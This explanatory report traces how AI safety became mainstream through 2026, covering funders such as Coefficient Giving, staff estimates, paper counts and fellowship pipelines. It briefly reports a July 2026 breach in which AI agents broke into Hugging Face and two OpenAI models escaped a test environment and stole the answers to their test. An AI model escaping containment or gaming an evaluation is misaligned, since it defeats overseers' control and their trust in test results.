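# How researchers and funders respond as AI safety becomes mainstream

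## What it means for AI safety to become mainstream

AI safety is the effort to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some people do technical research on AI systems. Others work on governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that limit how companies build and use those systems. Still others train newcomers, run organisations or provide funding. The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations whose main work is AI safety, so it doesn't include an engineer who tests a bank's chatbot once a year.

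For most of its history, AI safety was a tiny field, and few other AI researchers took much notice of it. Since 2015, and much faster since late 2022, concern about AI risk has spread from that community to universities, companies, governments and the public, a process called mainstreaming. It has drawn in people who want to work on the problem and donors who promise to fund the work, though the new workers and the promised funding seldom arrive at the same time or in matching amounts.

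### The work, the employers and the money

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks from AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from wide adoption. The AI safety field concentrates on the more severe of these risks, above all loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

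*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides research priorities into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience. A researcher might test whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack, check that a system does what its designers specified, build monitors that catch a model misbehaving while it runs, or plan how institutions should respond to an accident. In one example of safety research, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, as one of two main outside groups to analyse a July 2026 breach in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

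AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers. So do university groups, including some at Berkeley and Oxford, and nonprofits such as Redwood and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Governments also employ people, mostly in institutes that test advanced models. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute. The companies pay their own teams, and taxpayers fund the institutes. Much of the nonprofit work and some of the university work depend on philanthropy.

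The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving employs the grantmakers, who find and assess projects and recommend which ones a donor should support. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It also supports other causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Across all its causes, it directed over $1 billion in 2025 by its own count, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

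AI companies are rich, but there is an economic argument for donors to fund safety work as well. Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that competing companies will spend too little on safety because the rewards for making AI more capable are immediate and go to the company that does it, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, added in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments move slowly, that the government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that one does not necessarily want companies regulating themselves. Berger has an obvious interest in the case for philanthropy, and some critics in the industry think the safety fears are overblown. The economic argument is a familiar one about costs that fall on outsiders, and it gives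 a reason to expect underspending but doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

### How attention rose, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, brought about 80 researchers, industry leaders and scholars to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. Relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before then, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). By the end of the meeting nearly everyone had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and thousands of others signed afterwards. Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants. In December a Washington Post article argued that the movement had gone mainstream that year. In hindsight that claim was early, since the field's first formal grant competition had just funded 37 projects.

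OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving the general public access to a capable AI system. Six months later, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time called it their most unified statement yet on the subject.

Governments followed in the autumn of 2023. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Leaders at the summit commissioned the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. In 2025 both institutes dropped "Safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American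 one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

AI safety became a leading political issue in 2026. On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the total passed 1,200 the next. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, linked the alarm to the Hugging Face break-in, in which two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and stolen the answers to a test they were taking. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company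 to slow down. The Puerto Rico letter had called only for research eleven years earlier.

The United Nations took up the subject in the same year. According to Secretary-General António Guterres, 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never before joined any discussion on AI. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop the framework within a year. But the UN news service's account, published by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quotes a call to "begin discussions" and mentions no deadline.

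### Interest, capacity and deployed money

Signatures and speeches are evidence of interest, which is easy to observe and express. Capacity, meaning people who are able to do the work, is harder to build. It is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers who add up to one. The July letter added no capacity on the day it appeared. Some who signed it, such as Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, were already in the field, and others went back to building models. Many interested newcomers learn to do AI safety work through a fellowship, which is a paid and mentored training programme lasting a few months.

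Deployed money is money that a funder has granted to projects, rather than money pledged, held or budgeted. These amounts can differ widely. Musk's Puerto Rico donation, announced in January 2015, was $10 million. The Future of Life Institute offered about $6 million of it in its first competition, and Musk's terms spread that sum evenly over three years. Projects could therefore draw on about $2 million of his money a year, a fifth of the announced amount.

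*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says Coefficient Giving is on course to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026. A commitment counts in the year the funder makes it, but the money can be spent over a much longer period. The $68 million for Epoch AI, for instance, covers three years. Participants at the Barbados summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for the purpose, but these calls are further from actual spending than a grant commitment is.

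### The terms, with the 2015 grant round as an example

A response lag is the time between a rise in interest and the resulting rise in working researchers or in money paid out. The Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference ended on 5 January 2015, and the institute named the grant winners on 1 July, about six months later. That was quick for a new field, but Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the round, later judged that parts of it would have gone more smoothly with more planning and a less compressed schedule. Money can now move much faster. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after its first conversation with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman. The funder chose to publicise this case, so it was probably faster than most. The lag for people is separate, because a newly funded institute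 still has to recruit mathematicians.

Every funder also has a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. Coefficient Giving's bar is high enough that it expects to keep refusing many proposals in 2026, including some good ones. Nobody can calculate this value for most AI safety work, so in practice grantmakers decide whether a project meets the bar by using their judgement and comparing it with other projects.

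The funding gap is the money that projects above a stated bar could use but do not receive. In 2015 Open Philanthropy concluded that Musk's $6 million would leave strong proposals unfunded and added $1,186,000, enough to cover everything the review panel had placed in its top group. The gap was therefore about $1.2 million by the panel's bar. It would have been far larger if it had counted all of the nearly 300 applicants.

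Even that well-documented gap is uncertain. Early in the round, the institute polled its reviewers and shared an estimate of how many high-quality proposals it had. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied, in effect applying a different bar. Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found money elsewhere, which would make the true gap smaller. But the gap could also be larger than it appeared. The institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Applicants trimmed their budgets, and some strong teams withdrew between rounds, possibly for that reason. A gap measured from applications leaves out people who never apply and money that applicants could use but don't request.

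A field is funding-constrained when its main limit is a lack of money, and talent-constrained when its main limit is a lack of suitable people. The 2015 round was funding-constrained because the budget ran out while there were still proposals to fund. Coefficient Giving describes a talent-constrained field in 2026, with more promising projects than people to work on them. One way to tell which constraint applies is to compare what an extra million dollars would achieve with what ten more qualified researchers would.

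Some of the long-running argument over whether AI safety lacks people or money comes from people seeing different parts of the funding process. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its own impact. To a donor, that is a shortage of talent, because the money exists but grantmakers are scarce. An applicant who waits months for a reply, or never gets one, experiences it as a shortage of money.

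### Why the order of arrival matters

Interest in AI risk has jumped at least three times: after the Puerto Rico conference, after ChatGPT's release, and again in 2026. The response to each jump can be measured by how much capacity and deployed money rose, and how long each took to rise.

Researchers who enter the field before there is enough funding may leave. Open Philanthropy made its 2015 grant partly because it did not want talented applicants to be demoralised by rejection and unwilling to do AI safety research in future. This fear was not based on a count of actual departures, but it is plausible for academics who can work on something else.

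Organisations need time to hire, plan and expand, and money sits idle if it arrives before they are ready. Coefficient Giving concludes that a dollar they receive now is worth more than a dollar in two years. It also expects a wave of new donors and is enlarging the field before they arrive, but it doesn't claim to know how big the wave will be or when it will come.

Unspent money can still be used later and may earn a return in the meantime, but a researcher who has taken another job may not come back. By that reasoning, a shortage of money is worse than a shortage of people. The comparison changes if time is short. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society, could arrive within the next few years. Money left unspent until then for lack of a team to fund would come too late to help prepare.

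## How many researchers have entered

Nobody keeps an official register of people who work on AI safety, so estimates of the field's size come from counting either staff at organisations known to do the work or papers on the subject. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of staff nearly tripled, while the number of papers rose about ninefold on one count and more than fifteenfold on another.

### Staff at known organisations

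Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the fullest public estimate of the field's staff. It estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy. Its estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 300 were technical.

McAleese built the 2025 estimate from lists of 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations. For each one, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then guessed how many people worked on safety. The technical list counts 50 FTEs at Britain's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic and 10 at Redwood Research. Some entries are uncertain. For example, Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, originally appeared twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other, and now appears once with 30.

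The field grew from 400 to 1,100 people in three years, or 40% a year (400 × 1.40³ ≈ 1,100). Technical staff grew by 26% a year and non-technical staff by 71%, though the starting count for the second figure is doubtful. A critic of the 2022 estimate argued that about 55 people did non-technical work at the time, not the 93 McAleese first estimated.

McAleese himself reports slower growth, of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. He fitted curves to the whole period from 2010 to 2025 and assumed that every organisation had as many staff when it opened as it did in 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. The assumption overcounts staff in the early years, which makes growth look slower. A reader who remembered 2015 objected that there were at most 30 researchers then, and McAleese agreed that his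 figure of about 50 was too high.

The assumption matters even over the past three years. The listed technical organisations that existed in 2022 total 386 FTEs at their 2025 sizes. Growth from 386 to the 604 FTEs active in 2025 is only 16% a year.

The 26% rate may be too high, because McAleese's 2025 list covers more organisations and some of the apparent newcomers were already in the field. It could also be too low, because the 2022 estimate included an allowance of about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 list doesn't. About 20% a year is a reasonable estimate for technical staff at known organisations. Governance and advocacy grew faster, from a smaller base.

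### The people missing from the count

There is no comparable recount for 2026. A forum user extrapolated from McAleese's figures to about 1,400 FTEs. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, speaking personally, replied that this was probably too low because the 2025 figures had already missed staff at AI companies and academics doing relevant work. The grantmaker had no better number.

The evidence on companies supports the objection. McAleese lists 85 technical FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, plus 20 in governance at the first two. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much larger figure in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which appeared in Mint. The companies had declined to give Olson staff numbers, so Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.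 It identified 373 people working full time on safety at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, three times McAleese's figure for the company.

Glass.ai used a broad definition that included fellows on temporary contracts, people who report security bugs for a reward, and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Many of these people would not count as working mainly on severe risks. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, and again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. Replacing McAleese's figure with Glass.ai's would raise his total for 2025 by about 270, to nearly 1,400.

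Company staff are also becoming harder to count. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. An outsider can look up the members of a safety team, but cannot easily tell how much time a general researcher spends on safety.

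Universities pose a similar problem. McAleese lists 10 technical FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there estimated about 18. The same researcher pointed out that the list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. Some governance figures, however, look too high. McAleese lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

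McAleese's revisions to his earlier estimates also suggest an undercount. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had done technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that figure to more than 100. A reader noticed that the revisions always went upwards, as if McAleese kept finding people who had been in the field for years. The reader calculated that if the same is happening now, the current technical count is 50% to 100% too low, and the true number for 2025 was between 900 and 1,200. McAleese accepted that he had added organisations, but noted that his new assumption of constant staffing also raised the figures for earlier years. The correction is therefore probably smaller than the reader's range. A total of around 1,500 for 2025 is consistent with all of this evidence, and 1,100 is better understood as the number of people at organisations already known for safety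 work.

### Papers at conferences and on arXiv

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Three of the most important, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified every paper by its title and abstract and put 2,328 in AI safety, a category separate from ethics, general reliability and truthfulness.

A count of conference papers misses a lot of safety research, including reports, blog posts and work that reviewers rejected. The table therefore also shows the number of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work without waiting for peer review. The arXiv count comes from a single search for phrases specific to AI safety, and each paper counts once even if it contains several of them.

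| Year | Safety papers on arXiv | Safety papers at the three conferences | All papers accepted there | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | – | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 351 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 427 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 890 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | – | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

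The conferences grew quickly, so the number of safety papers would have risen somewhat anyway. From 2022 to 2025, safety papers rose 15.5-fold, from 48 to 744, as the total number of accepted papers rose 2.5-fold and the share on safety rose 6.3-fold. Conference growth alone would have produced about 118 safety papers in 2025, and the larger safety share alone about 304. On a logarithmic scale, conference growth accounts for about a third of the rise and the larger share for two-thirds. The split is almost the same for 2019 to 2025, when safety papers increased 83-fold.

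Silva (2026) found much the same pattern in *Whose Safety?*, which examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences as part of a critique of the field's neglect of racial harm. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The fastest growth again came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580.

The two conference counts are not fully independent, because the ten conferences include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and both counts used language models from DeepSeek. But Silva also ran a sample of papers through Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research. They agreed 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper or a side note, and chance would produce much of that agreement. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than the exact number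 of papers in any year.

### Why papers grew faster than staff

The number of technical AI safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025 by McAleese's figures, while safety papers on arXiv rose nearly ninefold. Staff missing from the count can't fully explain the difference. Even if there were 1,200 technical researchers in 2025, the top of the range suggested by past revisions, and the 2022 figure was correct, their number would only have quadrupled.

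Most of the additional papers came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, either through an author's affiliation or in the acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available (16%) had such a link. The number of papers without one rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85% of the total increase.

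That figure is probably a little high. The links come from a computer search for names on a fixed list, and the search missed roughly a tenth of affiliations. A university group that works only on safety also counts as an outsider if its name is not on the list. Neither problem is big enough to reverse the result.

Many of the outsiders seem to write about safety only occasionally. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers by keyword and then had a language model check the results. Of 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, 1,233 (about 13%) had written more than one paper in the collection.

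The method makes repeat authors look rarer than they are. Authors who write several papers are more likely to use an ethics keyword in one of them, which moves them into a mixed category. Those whose first paper appeared in 2025 have also had little time to write another. But even among all 20,690 safety and ethics authors, only 22% had two or more papers. Someone who spends one month a year on a safety paper counts as one author but adds only a twelfth of a full-time researcher to the field.

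Another possible explanation is that researchers now write faster with the help of AI. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for computer science as a whole. It split credit for each paper equally among its authors, so that the number of papers equals the number of authors times their average output. From 2022 to 2025, growth in the number of authors accounted for 99% of the growth in papers on arXiv. Crediting only the first author of each paper lowered the figure to 91%.

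People who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, but the average stayed stable because many newcomers published fewer papers each. About three-quarters of the people who first posted computer science papers to arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Li and colleagues did not look at safety separately. If safety follows the general pattern, its new papers come mainly from additional authors, many of them experienced researchers who have changed subject or added one.

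Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how many people write safety papers. A computer scientist who posts to arXiv produces about half a paper a year when credit is divided among co-authors. At that rate, the 3,813 safety papers of 2025 equal a year's output from about 7,600 authors. The real number must be higher, because many authors also wrote papers on other subjects that year. McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs in the same year.

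Papers are an especially poor guide to how much safety work companies do. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model sort 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles. The safety share appeared to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety work on a separate website that Finke had not searched, and that companies rarely publish the research that makes their leading models more capable. A company could double its safety staff without visibly changing its mix of publications.

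### Did mainstreaming cause the growth?

The timing of the papers is consistent with a response to ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The number of safety papers on arXiv grew by 22% in 2022, 108% in 2023 and 146% in 2024, then by 74% in 2025. At the three conferences, the share of papers on safety rose from 1.0% to 1.5% in 2023 and then jumped to 4.2% in 2024. The conference calendar would explain the later jump. Authors submit papers months in advance, and the ICLR deadline falls in the year before the conference, so much of the work begun after ChatGPT's release could not appear until 2024. The response lag was therefore about one year on arXiv and up to two at conferences.

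Timing alone can't show why researchers changed subject. The same period brought the extinction statement by the heads of the leading AI companies, the Bletchley summit and the first government safety institutes. ChatGPT spread concern, but it also drew attention to a new kind of system that machine-learning researchers wanted to study, whether or not they worried about severe risks. Someone might write a paper on tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards because they fear a catastrophe or because they enjoy breaking software.

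The papers' topics suggest that this second motive was important. In Silva's collection, 72% of safety papers dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended). All three are useful for reducing severe risks, but they also interest people who just want to understand language models or build better products. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about deceptive AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks or methods for controlling a model that might misbehave. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers did not describe any harm.

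Abstracts are short and may leave out the reasons for doing the work. A better test would be whether safety's share rose among papers about language models. If it did not, the growth in safety papers would mostly reflect the growth of language-model research. None of these counts includes that comparison.

General growth in machine learning explains some, but not most, of the rise in safety papers. Larger conferences account for a third of the increase at conferences. On arXiv, computer science papers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025, judging by Li and colleagues' figures, while safety papers rose almost elevenfold. AI ethics research stayed at 5% to 7% of papers in Silva's ten conferences throughout the period, so the rise in safety papers was not part of a general turn towards the social effects of AI.

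Relabelling is harder to rule out. Researchers who already worked on making models reliable had a reason to call their work safety once the term became fashionable. The arXiv count is vulnerable to this because it depends on the words authors choose. The conference count is less vulnerable because the language model classified each paper by subject, using the same definition for every year. But it relied on abstracts, which authors can reword to make their work sound more like safety research.

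Alignment training is the most obvious candidate. One of its main techniques, which uses human ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour, began as safety research and is now a standard step in making commercial chatbots. The three conferences accepted 457 papers on alignment training between 2019 and 2026. Even if none of them counted as safety research and all of them had appeared in 2025, there would still have been 287 other safety papers that year, six times the total for 2022.

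Silva also found that safety became more central to the papers as their number grew. If authors had just been adding a fashionable phrase to unrelated work, we would expect it to have become less central. But the two language models' ratings agreed less on centrality than on any other judgement, so this is only weak evidence. Relabelling probably explains some of the growth, but not most of it.

Hiring by the big AI companies can't account for much of the increase in papers either. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the safety papers at the three conferences, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if those totals don't overlap, the three companies contributed to only about a tenth of the safety papers. New paid training programmes also contributed few papers directly. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led 48 of the papers, or about 2%, which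 was more than any other organisation on the list. Some former fellows will have gone on to publish from universities, where their papers no longer show the link to MATS.

The timing makes ChatGPT a less likely cause of the growth in staff. McAleese's count of technical staff starts to climb quickly around 2020, well before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Of the technical organisations on his list, 14 date from 2022, 10 from 2023 and 15 from 2024. Most of those founded in 2022 must have been planned before the release, so new organisations did not appear noticeably faster after it.

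The change is clearer in governance and advocacy. McAleese's published table lists 45 non-technical organisations. Twenty of them date from 2023 or later, and they employ about 195 of the table's 489 full-time-equivalent staff. They include campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI, which seek public and political support for limits on AI development. The potential audience for these campaigns was much larger after ChatGPT.

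Mainstreaming has most clearly added staff at the institutes that Britain and the United States announced around the Bletchley summit, which exist because governments took up the issue. McAleese puts their combined staff at 85 FTEs, about an eighth of the field's growth since 2022. Including the European AI Office, which opened in 2024, would add another 50 and bring the proportion to nearly a fifth. That office is a less clear case because the European Union's AI law covers many ordinary uses of AI as well as the most severe risks.

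## From interest to a research job: the steps and the delays

The number of technical staff at known safety organisations has grown by about 20% a year, but the number of people trying to join them has grown faster. Newcomers who succeed typically take six months to two years to get from first interest to a full-time job, depending mainly on the skills they started with.

### The steps

Most newcomers begin with an introductory course. BlueDot, which runs some of the best-known ones, offers a free 30-hour course that takes about a week of full-time study, or several weeks of evenings. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* calls it the first step most people take in their AI safety careers. BlueDot has an interest in that claim, but other organisations also refer people to it. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a comparison of rejection letters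 from more than 20 organisations, found that almost half recommended BlueDot, which is little help to applicants who have already taken its courses.

Future technical researchers also need practical skills. ARENA, a one-month programme, teaches them to build and examine the kind of model behind modern chatbots, and people who don't get a place can work through the material on their own. The next step is a first research project under a mentor, which is usually part-time, unpaid and online, and lasts about three months. SPAR, one programme that arranges these projects, has taken about 300 people in a single round.

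Full-time paid fellowships are harder to get into and involve a long wait. MATS closed applications for its autumn 2026 fellowship on 7 June and ran it from 28 September to 4 December, so successful applicants waited 16 weeks to start a 10-week programme. OpenAI (2026) announced its first Safety Fellowship on 6 April. The fellows started on 14 September and will finish on 5 February 2027, ten months after the announcement.

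A fellowship doesn't always lead straight to a job. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that about 70% of its recent fellows stayed on with funded extensions of up to six months. Of the people on MATS's spring 2024 extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of leaving, while 17% had not found work by that December. A third were doing independent research, often a stopgap between short grants, and only 6% were at technical safety organisations.

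### Three routes

The table gives rough durations for people who reach a full-time job. These estimates come from programme dates and individual accounts, not from a study that followed people from start to finish.

| Step | Student starting out | Machine-learning researcher changing topic | Senior professional changing career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | 1–4 weeks | Up to 2 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
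| Building skills and a track record | 4–10 months | 1–3 months | 6–12 months |
| Waiting for a fellowship to start | 4–5 months | 4–5 months, or none | Usually none |
| Fellowship and any extension | 3–9 months | 3 months, or none | Usually none |
| Finding a job | Up to 5 months | 2–5 months | 3–8 months |
| Total | 1–2½ years | 3–16 months | 9–21 months |

Students take longest because they have to learn how to do research as well as AI safety, and the most selective fellowships expect evidence of both. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who had not yet done a fellowship, described applying with a first-author conference paper on another subject and a summer internship spent attacking AI models to find their weaknesses.

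Many students also need more than one attempt. About 26% of applicants for MATS's summer 2026 programme had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Mentors listed 15.2% of these returning applicants as people they wanted, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some had probably improved in the meantime, but the weakest of those rejected earlier may not have applied again. Each rejection delays people who eventually get in by about four to six months.

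An experienced machine-learning researcher can skip most of these steps and may go straight to a top fellowship or a job. Those who keep their current post can start even sooner, because they don't need to get into a program or a new job before writing a safety paper. That helps explain why researchers were posting more safety papers on arXiv within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Engineers who already work at an AI company have an advantage in getting the jobs that turn safety research into working products. Hiring managers at these companies told MATS that they rely heavily on internal candidates for such jobs, because outsiders don't know the company's systems.

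Senior professionals, by contrast, may already be able to do the work but struggle to convince an employer of it. *AI safety is maturing*, which draws on interviews with organisations in the field, reports that several participants think a competent senior person can learn enough about AI safety for most non-research roles in weeks. The professional judgement those roles need takes years to develop. Even so, getting hired is slow. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, reports in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) that six months of volunteering for two safety organisations, alongside paid work elsewhere, produced promising leads but no contract.

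Others do find jobs in AI safety. In *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background*, a former school principal who had since worked in evaluation and consulting describes moving into a full-time role in about a year. But the process can be much harder. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals and seven people on the hiring side. It describes a candidate who went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals had reached a point where carrying on no longer felt sustainable. Most of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so their experiences may be worse than usual.

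### How many people get through

According to an April 2026 review of talent constraints in AI safety, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete research fellowships that year. It reported acceptance rates below 3% at many programmes, yet many had unfilled places. The figures came from unpublished research by the reviewer, who had been in the field for only four months. The estimate of the total is rough, but it is the best one publicly available.

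MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 878 for the following winter. It counts 1,454 for summer 2025, 1,296 for the winter after that and 2,210 for summer 2026. Summer programmes attract more applicants than winter ones, so the fairest comparison is between summers. Summer applications rose by 23% from 2024 to 2025 and by 52% from 2025 to 2026.

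The number of places has grown too. MATS now takes about 120 fellows at a time and moved from two programmes a year to three in 2026, which gives it room for about 360 fellows a year. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where the summer 2026 applicants dropped out. After removing duplicates, MATS had 2,203 applications. A language model screened out 212 people who clearly fell short. MATS then used language models to score the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and let 804 apply to particular mentors. The mentors' teams interviewed or tested 519 of them and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

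MATS says that 80% of the people who finished its programme before 2025 work on AI safety, and that 10% co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Applying that 80% rate to fellowships in general would be a mistake.

MATS is among the most selective and best-connected programmes, and some of its fellows would have found safety jobs without it. Alumni figures can also overstate a programme's success. MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey and warned that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. "Working on AI safety" can also include independent research, which doesn't show that any employer had a job for the person.

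There is little evidence from other programmes. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships. An earlier analysis suggested that about as many stayed in the field as at MATS, but Clay later explained that it used no formal definition of working in AI safety and involved some guesswork. Clay's firmer finding is that more than 10% of all fellows went on to another fellowship. The share was 29.8% for ERA, a research fellowship, and 32.3% for Talos, which focuses on European policy.

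The size of the field is a further reason for doubt. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing fellowships in 2026 took safety jobs, they would fill 1,600 to 2,000 posts. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025. Even if the true number was nearer 1,500, the field would have to more than double in about a year. Some fellows will return to their degrees or do a second fellowship instead of looking for work, but most programmes almost certainly have a lower placement rate than MATS's earlier one, or will soon.

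The careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 AI safety and security posts on its job board in the three years to March 2026, or about 1,200 a year, according to *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*. The number of openings may be higher, because one advertisement can lead to several hires and some jobs never appear on the board, but many of the posts require far more experience than a typical fellow has.

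### Where the path narrows

The main obstacle for juniors is a shortage of people to supervise them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what their organisations needed. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. An organisation whose senior staff have no time left can't take on more beginners, even if it has money for their salaries, so it hires people who need little supervision and can contribute almost at once.

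Hiring mistakes are expensive, so managers look for proof that a candidate can work independently. They most trust their own experience of working with the candidate or a recommendation from a researcher they know. They give little weight to a professor's praise, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. A fellowship gives candidates a reference managers trust, but some employers find three months too short to tell whether someone is independent or just works well under close guidance.

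MATS reports that organisations have little room for juniors. This finding is more credible because MATS built its reputation on training juniors, and the finding does not help promote that work. However, MATS describes it as a synthesis of impressions and conducted fewer interviews about governance. BlueDot heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers, who most wanted people able to take responsibility for a piece of work and lead it.

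AI is probably making the problem worse. MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers could spot and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accepted it. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Juniors once were useful for running experiments while they learned to choose them, but AI agents may now run those experiments instead.

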